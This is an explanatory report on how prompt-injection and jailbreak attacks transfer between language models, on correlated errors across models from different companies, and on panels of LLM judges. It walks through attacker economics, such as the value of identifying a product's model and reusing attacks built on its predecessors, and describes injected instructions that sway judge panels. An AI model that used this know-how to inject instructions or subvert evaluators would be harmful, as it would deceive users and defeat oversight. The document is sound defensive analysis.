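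In a more direct test, described in the September system card, Gray Swan trained an attack program called Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. Without defences designed for prompt injection, 9.26% of its attempts succeeded on Fable 5.1, 2.68% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. The competition attacks had succeeded on Fable 5.1 in only 0.3% of coding cases, even with 15 attempts. Attacks developed on a model's predecessors may therefore work much better than general-purpose ones. But the two tests used different scenarios and attackers, and Gray Swan did not report how well Shade works when trained on another company's models.

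These results also contradict the simple theory of strength and resistance. Fable 5.1 resisted the competition attacks better than Opus 5 did, but it resisted Shade less well. If the ranking of models by resistance depends on the attack, no single attack is best against all of them, and an attacker gains something by knowing which model a product uses.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured the similarity of 20 open models by comparing how they internally represent 10,000 ordinary requests. Two models counted as similar if they placed the same requests close together. The more similar they were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No very similar pair had low transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had high transfer. The study tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, and an attacker can't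 make this comparison with a closed model because its internal workings are hidden.

Attacks that feed optimised lists of numbers directly into a model in place of words seem not to transfer at all. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that they failed on the other models tested. Someone who writes a hotel listing can supply only text, and text attacks transfer more readily.

### What knowing the model would add

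The 2026 replay figures allow a rough estimate of *V*, the value of knowing the model. An attack picked at random from the whole set works 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, and one picked from Opus's own attacks works at least 50% of the time. *V* is far smaller than that difference, because an attacker who doesn't know the model could also choose the Opus attacks, which work fairly well on the other models too.

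Suppose a product is equally likely to run Opus 4.5 or some other model *m*, and the attacker has the successful attacks on both. Without knowing the model, the attacker would normally use the Opus attacks. Knowing it helps only when the product runs *m*, by letting the attacker switch to *m*'s own attacks if those are better:

*V* = ½ · max(0, success of *m*'s own attacks on *m* − success of Opus attacks on *m*)

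Assuming *m*'s own attacks work 60% of the time when repeated, *V* is 8 percentage points if the Opus attacks work 44% of the time, the lowest rate in the table. *V* is zero if the Opus attacks work 60% of the time or more.

Identification helps an attacker more if they have no attack that works on the strongest model. Suppose the product runs either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1, and attacks developed against each model succeed on that model 50% of the time. If the attacks developed against Sonnet work on GPT-5.1 only 12% of the time, the bottom of their range, and those developed against GPT-5.1 do no better on Sonnet, an uninformed attacker succeeds 31% of the time and an informed one 50%, so *V* is 19 points. If the attacks developed against Sonnet work on GPT-5.1 40% of the time, *V* falls to 5 points.

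These estimates assume that the attacker already has working attacks, and finding them is often the hard part. At the competition's average success rates, finding one takes about 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 on Opus 4.5. Nobody found one for Opus in 24 of the 37 main scenarios. An attacker who learns that a product runs Gemini 2.5 Pro can develop an attack for it in relatively few attempts, without first trying to beat a stronger model. If the product runs Opus 4.5, the attacker may decide to look for another target.

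## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Some of the competition attacks, which people designed to make models fail, worked on several companies' models. Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. If different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, an attacker can exploit one without knowing which model a product uses, and a business gains less protection by switching supplier.

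Surveys can fairly directly measure reliance on a single supplier, which is one form of model monoculture. Shared failures of different models are harder to measure, since two models may both fail on a question simply because it is hard.

### Many customers, few suppliers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. About 63% had internal workflows built on outside companies' models. The centre produced the survey with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and several other institutions.

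These shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier. An attacker who guessed that a financial firm used OpenAI would usually be right, but the product under attack might still run on Google's model. An attacker who knew the supplier would still not know the version, and the versions of GPT-5.6 differed widely in how well they resisted the competition attacks.

Official figures from two years earlier show less concentration. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms reported, and 73% of the cloud providers. But that survey covered every kind of AI, and large general-purpose models accounted for only 17% of uses. The Bank planned another survey for 2026 and has a group of experts from the public and private sectors working on the risks of relying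 on a few model providers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considers this reliance a key vulnerability but says that limited data makes it hard to monitor.

In November 2026, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published a report on both kinds of monoculture, *The AI resilience challenge*. It uses "concentration" for reliance on common suppliers and "correlation" for the tendency of separate systems to fail in similar ways. The university warned in its announcement of the findings, *AI Resilience* (2026), that failures could spread across whole industries. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the report's example of concentration, a faulty update to security software that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024. The incident did not involve AI, but it shows how one supplier's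 error can reach many customers at once.

An outage like that is obvious immediately. Correlated systems keep running while making similar bad decisions, and people may notice the pattern only when complaints or insurance claims build up at several companies. A business can prepare for an outage by arranging a second supplier, but that supplier's model might make the same bad decisions.

The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that this scheme is only conceptual and gives no probabilities of failure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) says the study doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The interviews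 show that insurers worry about correlated errors, but measuring how common these errors are requires testing the models.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. It used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and one from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which includes many proprietary models. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. It excluded questions that both got right, because any two good models will often agree simply by being correct.

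If a question has *k* options, *k* − 1 of them are wrong, so two models choosing wrong options at random would agree 1/(*k* − 1) of the time. With four options, as on HELM, that is one time in three. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the rate for those is one time in nine.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
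| Expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance predicts | 100% | 97.5% |
| Extra agreement if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Extra agreement if both are unusually accurate | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last row is for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and is calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. On HELM, two such models from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared company and architecture mattered more than accuracy.

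Kim and colleagues conclude that models may be becoming more alike as they improve. Accurate models may also share mistakes because they get most easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors are on questions with a misleading option or a mistake in the answer key. On those questions, they would tend to choose the same wrong option even if their makers had nothing in common.

Some pairs of models make such similar mistakes that they probably have a common origin. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,000. They gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related. A business that bought both to avoid relying on one supplier would have gained almost nothing, and the product names would not have shown why,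 as with Cursor's Composer 2.

Shared mistakes can also bias an LLM judge. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that used their own answers to mark other models' answers, so a judge marked a mistake as correct if it had made the same one. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This could look like self-preference even if the judge didn't recognise its own company's style.

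The team also had 20 models from five companies rate how well each of 60 résumés matched each of 30 job descriptions. The team rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference that was not statistically significant. But both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so if the person rated a résumé too low, every model that rated it properly would appear to have made the same mistake.

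Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used one model that ranked applicants identically for each of them. Competent employers who decided independently would also leave more than 0.3% of applicants without interviews, because they would tend to reject the same weak applicants.

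### Forecasts from three companies

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for shared errors in predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

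The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise", so a user learns little more from asking all three than from asking one.

The correlation is less striking than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose 30% of the answers are yes, and two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and each forecaster's guesses have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. The correlation between their errors is then

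0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84

These forecasters have nothing in common, but their errors are more closely correlated than those of any two of the models. An unexpected outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are usually only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

The average errors are better evidence of a common fault. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, on average by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. They may have learned this from people. Human forecasts made on Metaculus before ChatGPT's release showed a similar pattern of bias across subjects, although the comparison covers only five subject categories. Human forecasts shifted somewhat in the models' direction after the release, but Spiro found that a general movement towards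 the true outcomes could explain the shift. The test was too small to rule out some influence from the models.

Spiro also warns that the models may have seen some of the answers in training, since many of the events happened before the models were built. To check, Spiro flagged the questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident, which made up 27.1% of the total. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 originally.

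This check can't remove every leaked answer, because it keeps questions whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen. It also removes questions that were simply easy, and on the harder set that remained, Gemini did hardly better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Leaked answers probably didn't cause the high correlation, but the study doesn't show how much of it would remain on questions about events none of the models could have read about.

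### Hard questions can look like a shared flaw

Two models with no flaw in common can still get the same items wrong. Suppose a fifth of the items in a test are hard and the rest are easy. Each model gets 80% of the hard items wrong and 5% of the easy ones. Within each group, the two models' errors are statistically independent.

| Items | Share of the test | One model errs | Both models err |
|---|---|---|---|
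| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

The bottom row is an average weighted by the share of each kind of item:

one model errs: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

both models err: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13

If the two models' errors were unrelated, a researcher who knew only that each model errs on 20% of items would expect both to err on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. The actual share is more than three times as high, and the correlation between their errors is 0.56. The excess comes entirely from the mixture of hard and easy items. To find a shared flaw, the researcher would have to check whether both models err on more than 64% of the hard items, the share expected if their errors on those items were unrelated.

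### What counts as independence

Real questions don't come labelled by difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) estimated difficulty from the models' results and used those estimates to reanalyse the two collections from Kim's study. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

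*P*(correct) = *σ*(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier items, and *a*ᵢ measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability. The team subtracted this probability from each actual result and checked whether the remainders for different models were still correlated.

When every question was assumed to be equally difficult, the models looked strongly correlated, as in earlier work. When difficulty could vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity between models could therefore come from their all succeeding on easy questions and failing on hard ones.

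This adjustment also removes some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues wanted to measure. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so HELM's 14,042 questions became 56,168 items. If most models choose the same wrong option, the method counts that option as hard to reject and attributes the models' agreement to difficulty, even if they all learned the same falsehood from the same web pages.

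A second experiment showed how adjusting for difficulty can hide a real similarity. The team first analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, and found almost no correlation after the adjustment, because any question that all of these models failed looked hard. Correlation appeared as the team added other companies' models. These models answered some of those questions correctly, so difficulty could no longer explain all the failures.

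The same thing happened with 40 simple programs of one type that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They looked unrelated until the team added programs of other types. If all the models in a study share a flaw, the method can't distinguish mistakes caused by that flaw from mistakes caused by hard questions.

Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of results, some definition of independence will count the models as independent. An extreme definition would assign each model a 100% chance of success on every item it answered correctly and a 0% chance on every item it failed. Each result would then follow from that model's own probability, leaving no agreement to explain. A useful definition has to be much less extreme, and the researcher decides how much less. The two experiments can't settle whether the models on HELM are fairly independent or so alike that the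 analysis fails to detect their similarity.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a study published on the website Future Shock, found a similar result with 27,842 questions and 395 models. A typical pair of models scored 0.498 on a measure of agreement where zero is the level predicted by their accuracy alone. After adjusting for question difficulty, the typical correlation was −0.018. These are different measures, so the gap between them isn't exactly the amount that difficulty explains. Only about 4% of possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to compare, and others can't repeat the whole analysis from the published data.

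Zinner then gave ten models 1,500 new questions. After the adjustment, models from different families still failed together slightly more often than difficulty predicted. The estimate was 0.068 (margin of error 0.039 to 0.093), and zero would mean no remaining connection. In both sets of tests, models that failed on similar questions did not group by company. This fits Kim's finding that company made little difference on HELM, but not the larger effect on Hugging Face. Zinner cautions that the supplier may still matter, and that using several suppliers doesn't guarantee the same number of independent models.

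### The attacker chooses the input

A business that wants to know whether two models have the same flaw needs to account for how hard the inputs are, but an attacker doesn't, because an input that confuses both models is useful whatever the reason. The attacker can also use only hard inputs, so the error rate on those matters much more than the average error rate.

In the invented example, a given model gets 20% of all items wrong, but 80% of the hard ones. The attacker can find hard items by testing items on any available model. If one model gets an item wrong, there is an 80% chance that the item is hard, and a second model will get it wrong 65% of the time. If two models get it wrong, a third will do so 79% of the time. These inputs transfer between models even though the models share no flaw.

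Shared difficulty also reduces what the attacker gains by identifying the model. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same item, and the attacker can test items on every model that the product might use. The attacker can then use an item that all of these models get wrong, without knowing which one the product uses. The table shows the average number of items the attacker would have to test to find one.

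| Models the product might use | Items to test with shared difficulty | Items to test if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 125 |
| 5 | 15 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 47 | about 10 million |

If there are two candidate models and the same items tend to be hard for both, identifying the model saves the attacker about three tests. If their errors were unrelated, it would save 20. With ten candidates and unrelated errors, finding an item that works on all of them would be practically impossible, so the attacker would have a strong reason to identify the model first.

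Real attackers usually need a model to make a particular mistake. The hotel owner from the first section gains nothing if the assistant wrongly recommends a rival. But the owner might describe a compulsory fee so ambiguously that most models leave it out of the total price, making the hotel look cheaper than it is. Kim's measure is relevant because it counts only cases where both models make the *same* mistake. However, its figures of 42% and 60% come from exam questions that weren't written to mislead models, so they don't show how often an ambiguous fee would fool a second travel assistant.

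Zinner also tested inputs meant to cause trouble. When the models received severely conflicting instructions, they failed together 4.3 times as often (margin of error 3.4 to 5.9). The effect of giving them the same false evidence was much less certain. Shared failures rose modestly in an older group of models, but the results for a newer group were too imprecise to show any change. Zinner notes that the test with conflicting instructions was deliberately extreme and doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in real products.

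## Mixing models in one decision: when it protects and when it does not

How well a panel of models protects a decision depends on the rule for combining their answers and on how often one input fools several of them at once.

### Three models and four rules

Suppose that a manipulated input fools each of three models 20% of the time, and that fooling one has no bearing on fooling the others. The chances are then

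at least one model: 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

at least two: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

all three: 0.2³ = 0.8%

If the travel site runs three agents that can each make a booking, the hotel owner from the first section needs to fool only one of them. The owner needs to fool two if the agents decide by majority vote, and all three if the site books only when they all agree. If the site picks one agent at random for each customer, the owner's chance of success stays at 20%.

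Real models share some weaknesses. Suppose that on 60% of occasions all three stand or fall together, still with a 20% chance of falling, and that they are independent the rest of the time. The chance of fooling a majority becomes

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10.4% = 16.2%

| Rule | Models the attacker must fool | Success if independent | Success if 60% of occasions are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model can act alone | Any one | 48.8% | 31.5% |
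| One model picked at random | That one | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote | Two | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| All must agree | Three | 0.8% | 12.3% |

Using different models helps when the attacker must fool several of them, but hurts when fooling any one is enough. In the first row, overlap between the models helps the business, because three agents that always behaved identically would bring the attacker's chance down to 20%. A company where each agent can spend money on its own is therefore safer with three copies of one model than with three different models.

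Requiring all models to agree makes it hard to get a bad listing accepted, but someone who wants a rival's listing rejected has to fool only one model, as in the first row. The rule also rejects good listings. If each model independently rejects 10% of them, the three together reject 27.1%. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) requires every judge to approve database code written by language models, because this rule suits deployments that put safety first.

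Averaging scores protects less than it might seem to. If three models would each give a text 5 out of 10 and the attacker raises one of the scores to 10, the average rises to 6.7, enough to clear a pass mark of 6. The median, the middle of the three scores, stays at 5.

A majority vote can also make an attack more likely to succeed. If an input fools each of three models independently with probability *p*, it fools a majority with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is below *p* only when *p* is under 50%. An input that fools each model 60% of the time fools the majority 65% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), adding independent voters makes a group more reliable if each is usually right and less reliable if each is usually wrong.

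Choosing a model at random leaves the 20% success rate unchanged but helps against tailored attacks. In the first section's invented market, an attacker who identifies the model succeeds 40% of the time. If the product picks one of the two models at random for each input, even an attacker who knows both names succeeds only 22.5% of the time, because they can't tell in advance which model will receive the input. Repeated attempts weaken this protection, since three independent tries at 20% give the attacker a 48.8% chance of succeeding at least once.

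### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the problem of shared failures in ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. A simpler, two-program form controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, where a large enough disagreement disconnected the system. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

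The case for the method rested on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

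Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of the cases, which is more than any of them did, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding on at least one of the million cases would have been about one in 5,000.

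This can happen without copying. When the researchers asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. People who work separately still have trouble with the same things, as the models in the previous section did.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded only that the method needs care and that any estimate of its reliability must allow for shared errors. Cost limited the method's use more than the dispute did. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), *N* versions cost around *N* times as much as one, so interest stayed mostly within safety-critical systems until language models made programs cheap to write.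 If the same model writes all the versions, though, they will probably be less independent than the students' were.

### When every firm picks the best algorithm

A monoculture can arise without anyone choosing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that each firm can have good reason to adopt the most accurate algorithm available, yet all of them can end up worse off than if they had relied on less accurate but independent judgments.

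In an invented example, two firms are each hiring one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate, and chance decides which firm chooses first. A firm using its own judgment finds the outstanding candidate half the time, if that person is still available. A shared algorithm ranks the candidate first 60% of the time and second 12%. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the second name on the same list. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

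| | The other firm uses its own judgment | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own judgment | 37.5% | 35% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 36% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and each has a 36% chance, compared with 37.5% if neither had adopted it. The second firm used to catch some of the first firm's mistakes, but it seldom can when they share a list. An applicant who learns to manipulate the algorithm also gains at both firms.

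The loss in the example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. Neither paper is about deliberate manipulation, which would add to the loss from sharing an algorithm.

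### Panels of judges

Panels of LLM judges became popular largely because of *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that three small models from different companies could replace one large judge. The paper compared GPT-4 with a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The judges marked answers to factual questions, and the researchers scored their agreement with human markers from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On one set of questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel's ranking of models was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking on Chatbot Arena.

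The panel was also less biased between models. On one set of questions, every model that also served as a judge rated itself higher than any other judge did. On another, the panel's errors varied less from model to model than any single judge's did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for the worst judge. At the prices of the time, the panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4.

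Part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's poor prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its score rose from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku, the panel's best member, scored 0.749 alone on the same questions, so the panel did only slightly better than Haiku.

Kohli (2026) looked directly at that advantage in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

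effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. However many judges with that correlation a business adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the invented example with shared occasions, the correlation is 0.6, and the three models are worth 1.4.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
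| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which answer is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge was not always the same model, and Kohli could identify it only because the right answers were known. Without those answers, a business might pick a worse judge, so a panel still protects somewhat against a bad choice. But agreement among the judges gives little assurance that their verdict is right. When all nine judges agreed on the first task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If they had been equally accurate but independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

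Kohli estimates that difficult items explain only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the first task. But Kohli measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, so failures on items that are easy for people but hard for every model count as a shared flaw. Jo and colleagues' method would classify those items as hard, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own results.

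Choosing judges from more companies helped less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

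Careful selection does a little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. They then replaced at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate judges. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and their errors were 25% to 56% more varied by the paper's measure. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A weaker judge that makes different mistakes adds more than a strong one that repeats another strong judge's mistakes. This selection relied on knowing the right answers.

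When the models on a panel share a bias, checking their scores against human scores can work better than adding more models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to score more than 10,000 diagnostic assessments, far more than its doctors could read. The models agreed closely with one another and generally well with the experts, but they were consistently stricter than the experts. The study corrected for this using 300 scores from the expert panel.

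### Manipulating a panel

Most of these tests used honest material, but *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested deliberate manipulation. The researchers inserted instructions into the texts being judged and counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed the verdict. The single judges were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, two of Google's Gemma 3 models and a small Llama. The most effective of the four attacks, which a search program had tuned using the models' responses, succeeded 43% to 74% of the time against single judges, 27% against mixed committees of five and 19% against committees of seven. The weakest attack succeeded 25% to 56% of the time against single judges, 15% against committees of five and 10% against committees of seven.

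These are the most encouraging figures for panels, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It lists five models, too few for a committee of seven different ones. The figure for committees of five doesn't follow from the single-judge rates either. The tuned attack's five success rates add up to 2.93, so on average it fools 2.93 of the five models. Let *x* be the chance that it fools a majority. It then fools at most five models when it wins and at most two when it loses, so

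5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) ≥ 2.93, which gives *x* ≥ 31%

No matter how the models' failures are related, the attack would therefore defeat a simple majority vote among those five at least 31% of the time, and about 66% of the time if the failures were independent. The reported 27% must come from a committee with other members, an attack that worked less well on them, or a different measure of success, such as comparing median scores. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the same attack, acknowledges that the usual voting theorem can't explain the protection by itself, because the theorem assumes independent members that are right more than half the time.

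Maloyan and Namiot also describe a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", in which entrants wrote short essays and scored points for making a panel of judges disagree. The winning entry combined a string of rare words with an instruction about the score. A single text can therefore change some judges' scores without changing others', which is enough for an attacker if the panel averages its scores. To win a majority vote, the attacker needs a text that sways most judges in the same direction, and the contest did not reward that.

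Texts of the second kind exist, at least for weak models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which one combined attack succeeded every time against OpenChat-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These models come from three developers, but the attack would have succeeded against a panel of all three under every rule in the first table. In the same tests, changing the judge's instructions altered its resistance by up to 40 percentage points, so an operator may gain more from improving the instructions than from adding a second model.

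Panels also have trouble judging material produced by an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) asked LLM judges whether attacks had made other models produce harmful answers. Single judges often did little better than guessing, and averaging several of them did not bring the results clearly into line with human assessments. An operator also cannot infer a combined system's strength from tests of its parts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that estimates based on such tests understated how often attacks got past several safeguards used together.

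The missing experiment would tell an attacker which models are on the panel, allow a fixed amount of work, and compare the best text against the whole panel with the best text against each member alone. Maloyan and Namiot do not make clear whether their search program targeted the committee's verdict or a single model. Without that comparison, the success rates against panels show how well panels resist particular attacks, and an attacker who prepares for the whole panel could do better.

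### Training models to fail separately

If models fail together because of how their developers train them, training them differently might help. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. In their setting, several banks or employers decide on the same applicant, who needs only one of them to say yes. They ask whether a developer with a single set of training data can produce *k* accurate models that seldom all get the same person wrong.

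Training each model on separate data would make it less likely that all of them are wrong about the same person. If a model trained on a random sample is wrong about a particular person with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on *k* separate samples are all wrong with probability *q*ᵏ. For three models and a *q* of 20%, that is the 0.8% in the first table.

When models are trained on the same data, whether mixing them protects a decision depends on why a model errs. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters, and a model trained with different choices may avoid an error caused by an unlucky one. But if the error comes from something missing in the data, every model trained on those data is likely to make it.

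The paper proves that reducing the second kind of error can require much more data. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual background, and that the data cover 1,000 qualified applicants. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group, in which case all the models may reject its members, no matter how many models the developer uses. To lower that chance to 1%, the developer needs data on about 4,600 qualified applicants. In some cases, lowering the chance of joint failure to *γ* requires an amount of data proportional to log(1/*γ*).

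For the first kind of error, the paper proves a more hopeful result, using a property called replicability. A training method is replicable for a given person if, with its random choices held fixed, it nearly always reaches the same decision about that person whichever sample it trains on. Let *ρ* be the largest chance that two samples lead to different decisions. If *q* is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √*ρ* the developer draws a sample for which

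chance that all *k* models are wrong ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

A consistent method can still produce varied models. If the sample hardly affects the decision, most of the variation must come from the random choices, and the developer can make new ones for each model. With a *q* of 5% and a *ρ* of 1%, the bound for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The theorem gives no bound for the other samples, which make up at most 10% of the total.

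The data required for replicability grow at least roughly in proportion to 1/*ρ*², so a *ρ* of 1% could mean thousands of times as much data. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend replicability only to developers who want it for other reasons. Otherwise, collecting a separate sample for each model takes less data. They also cite an existing result that favours splitting the data a developer already has. When a perfect rule exists and the training method can find it, the best guaranteed limit on how often two models trained on separate halves are both wrong is lower than the best guaranteed limit on how often a single model trained on all the data is wrong.

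The theorems cover yes-or-no decisions in which every case has a fixed correct answer. They don't yet cover text written by language models, and the main results leave out the errors that models share when developers build on the same pretrained model. The guarantees also apply to a person chosen without regard to how the models turned out. An attacker instead studies the finished models and looks for an input on which they all fail, which may exist even if such inputs are very rare. Finally, the paper aims to prevent every model from being wrong at once, but an attacker who needs only one bank to approve a fraudulent loan benefits when the banks' models make errors on different cases.

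### What a mixture costs

A panel of three similar models costs about three times as much to run as one. Verga and colleagues saved money only because their three models were small, and small models are often easier to fool. In the invented example, suppose the business keeps one model that the input fools 20% of the time and adds two cheap models that the input fools half the time. The input then fools the majority 35% of the time, so the business pays more and is easier to attack. Xu and colleagues' hiring panel, which added two small models to a larger judge, runs the same risk. In Kohli's panel, removing a member improved accuracy in six of nine cases. Five judges already supplied 90% of the effective votes that nine did, so adding more gained little.

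If three suppliers receive every job application, a leak at any one of them exposes the applicants, as in the first row of the table. The operator also has to retest the panel whenever a supplier changes its model. Picking one model at random avoids the cost of running all three, but two identical applications can then get different decisions, which an employer or a bank may find hard to defend.

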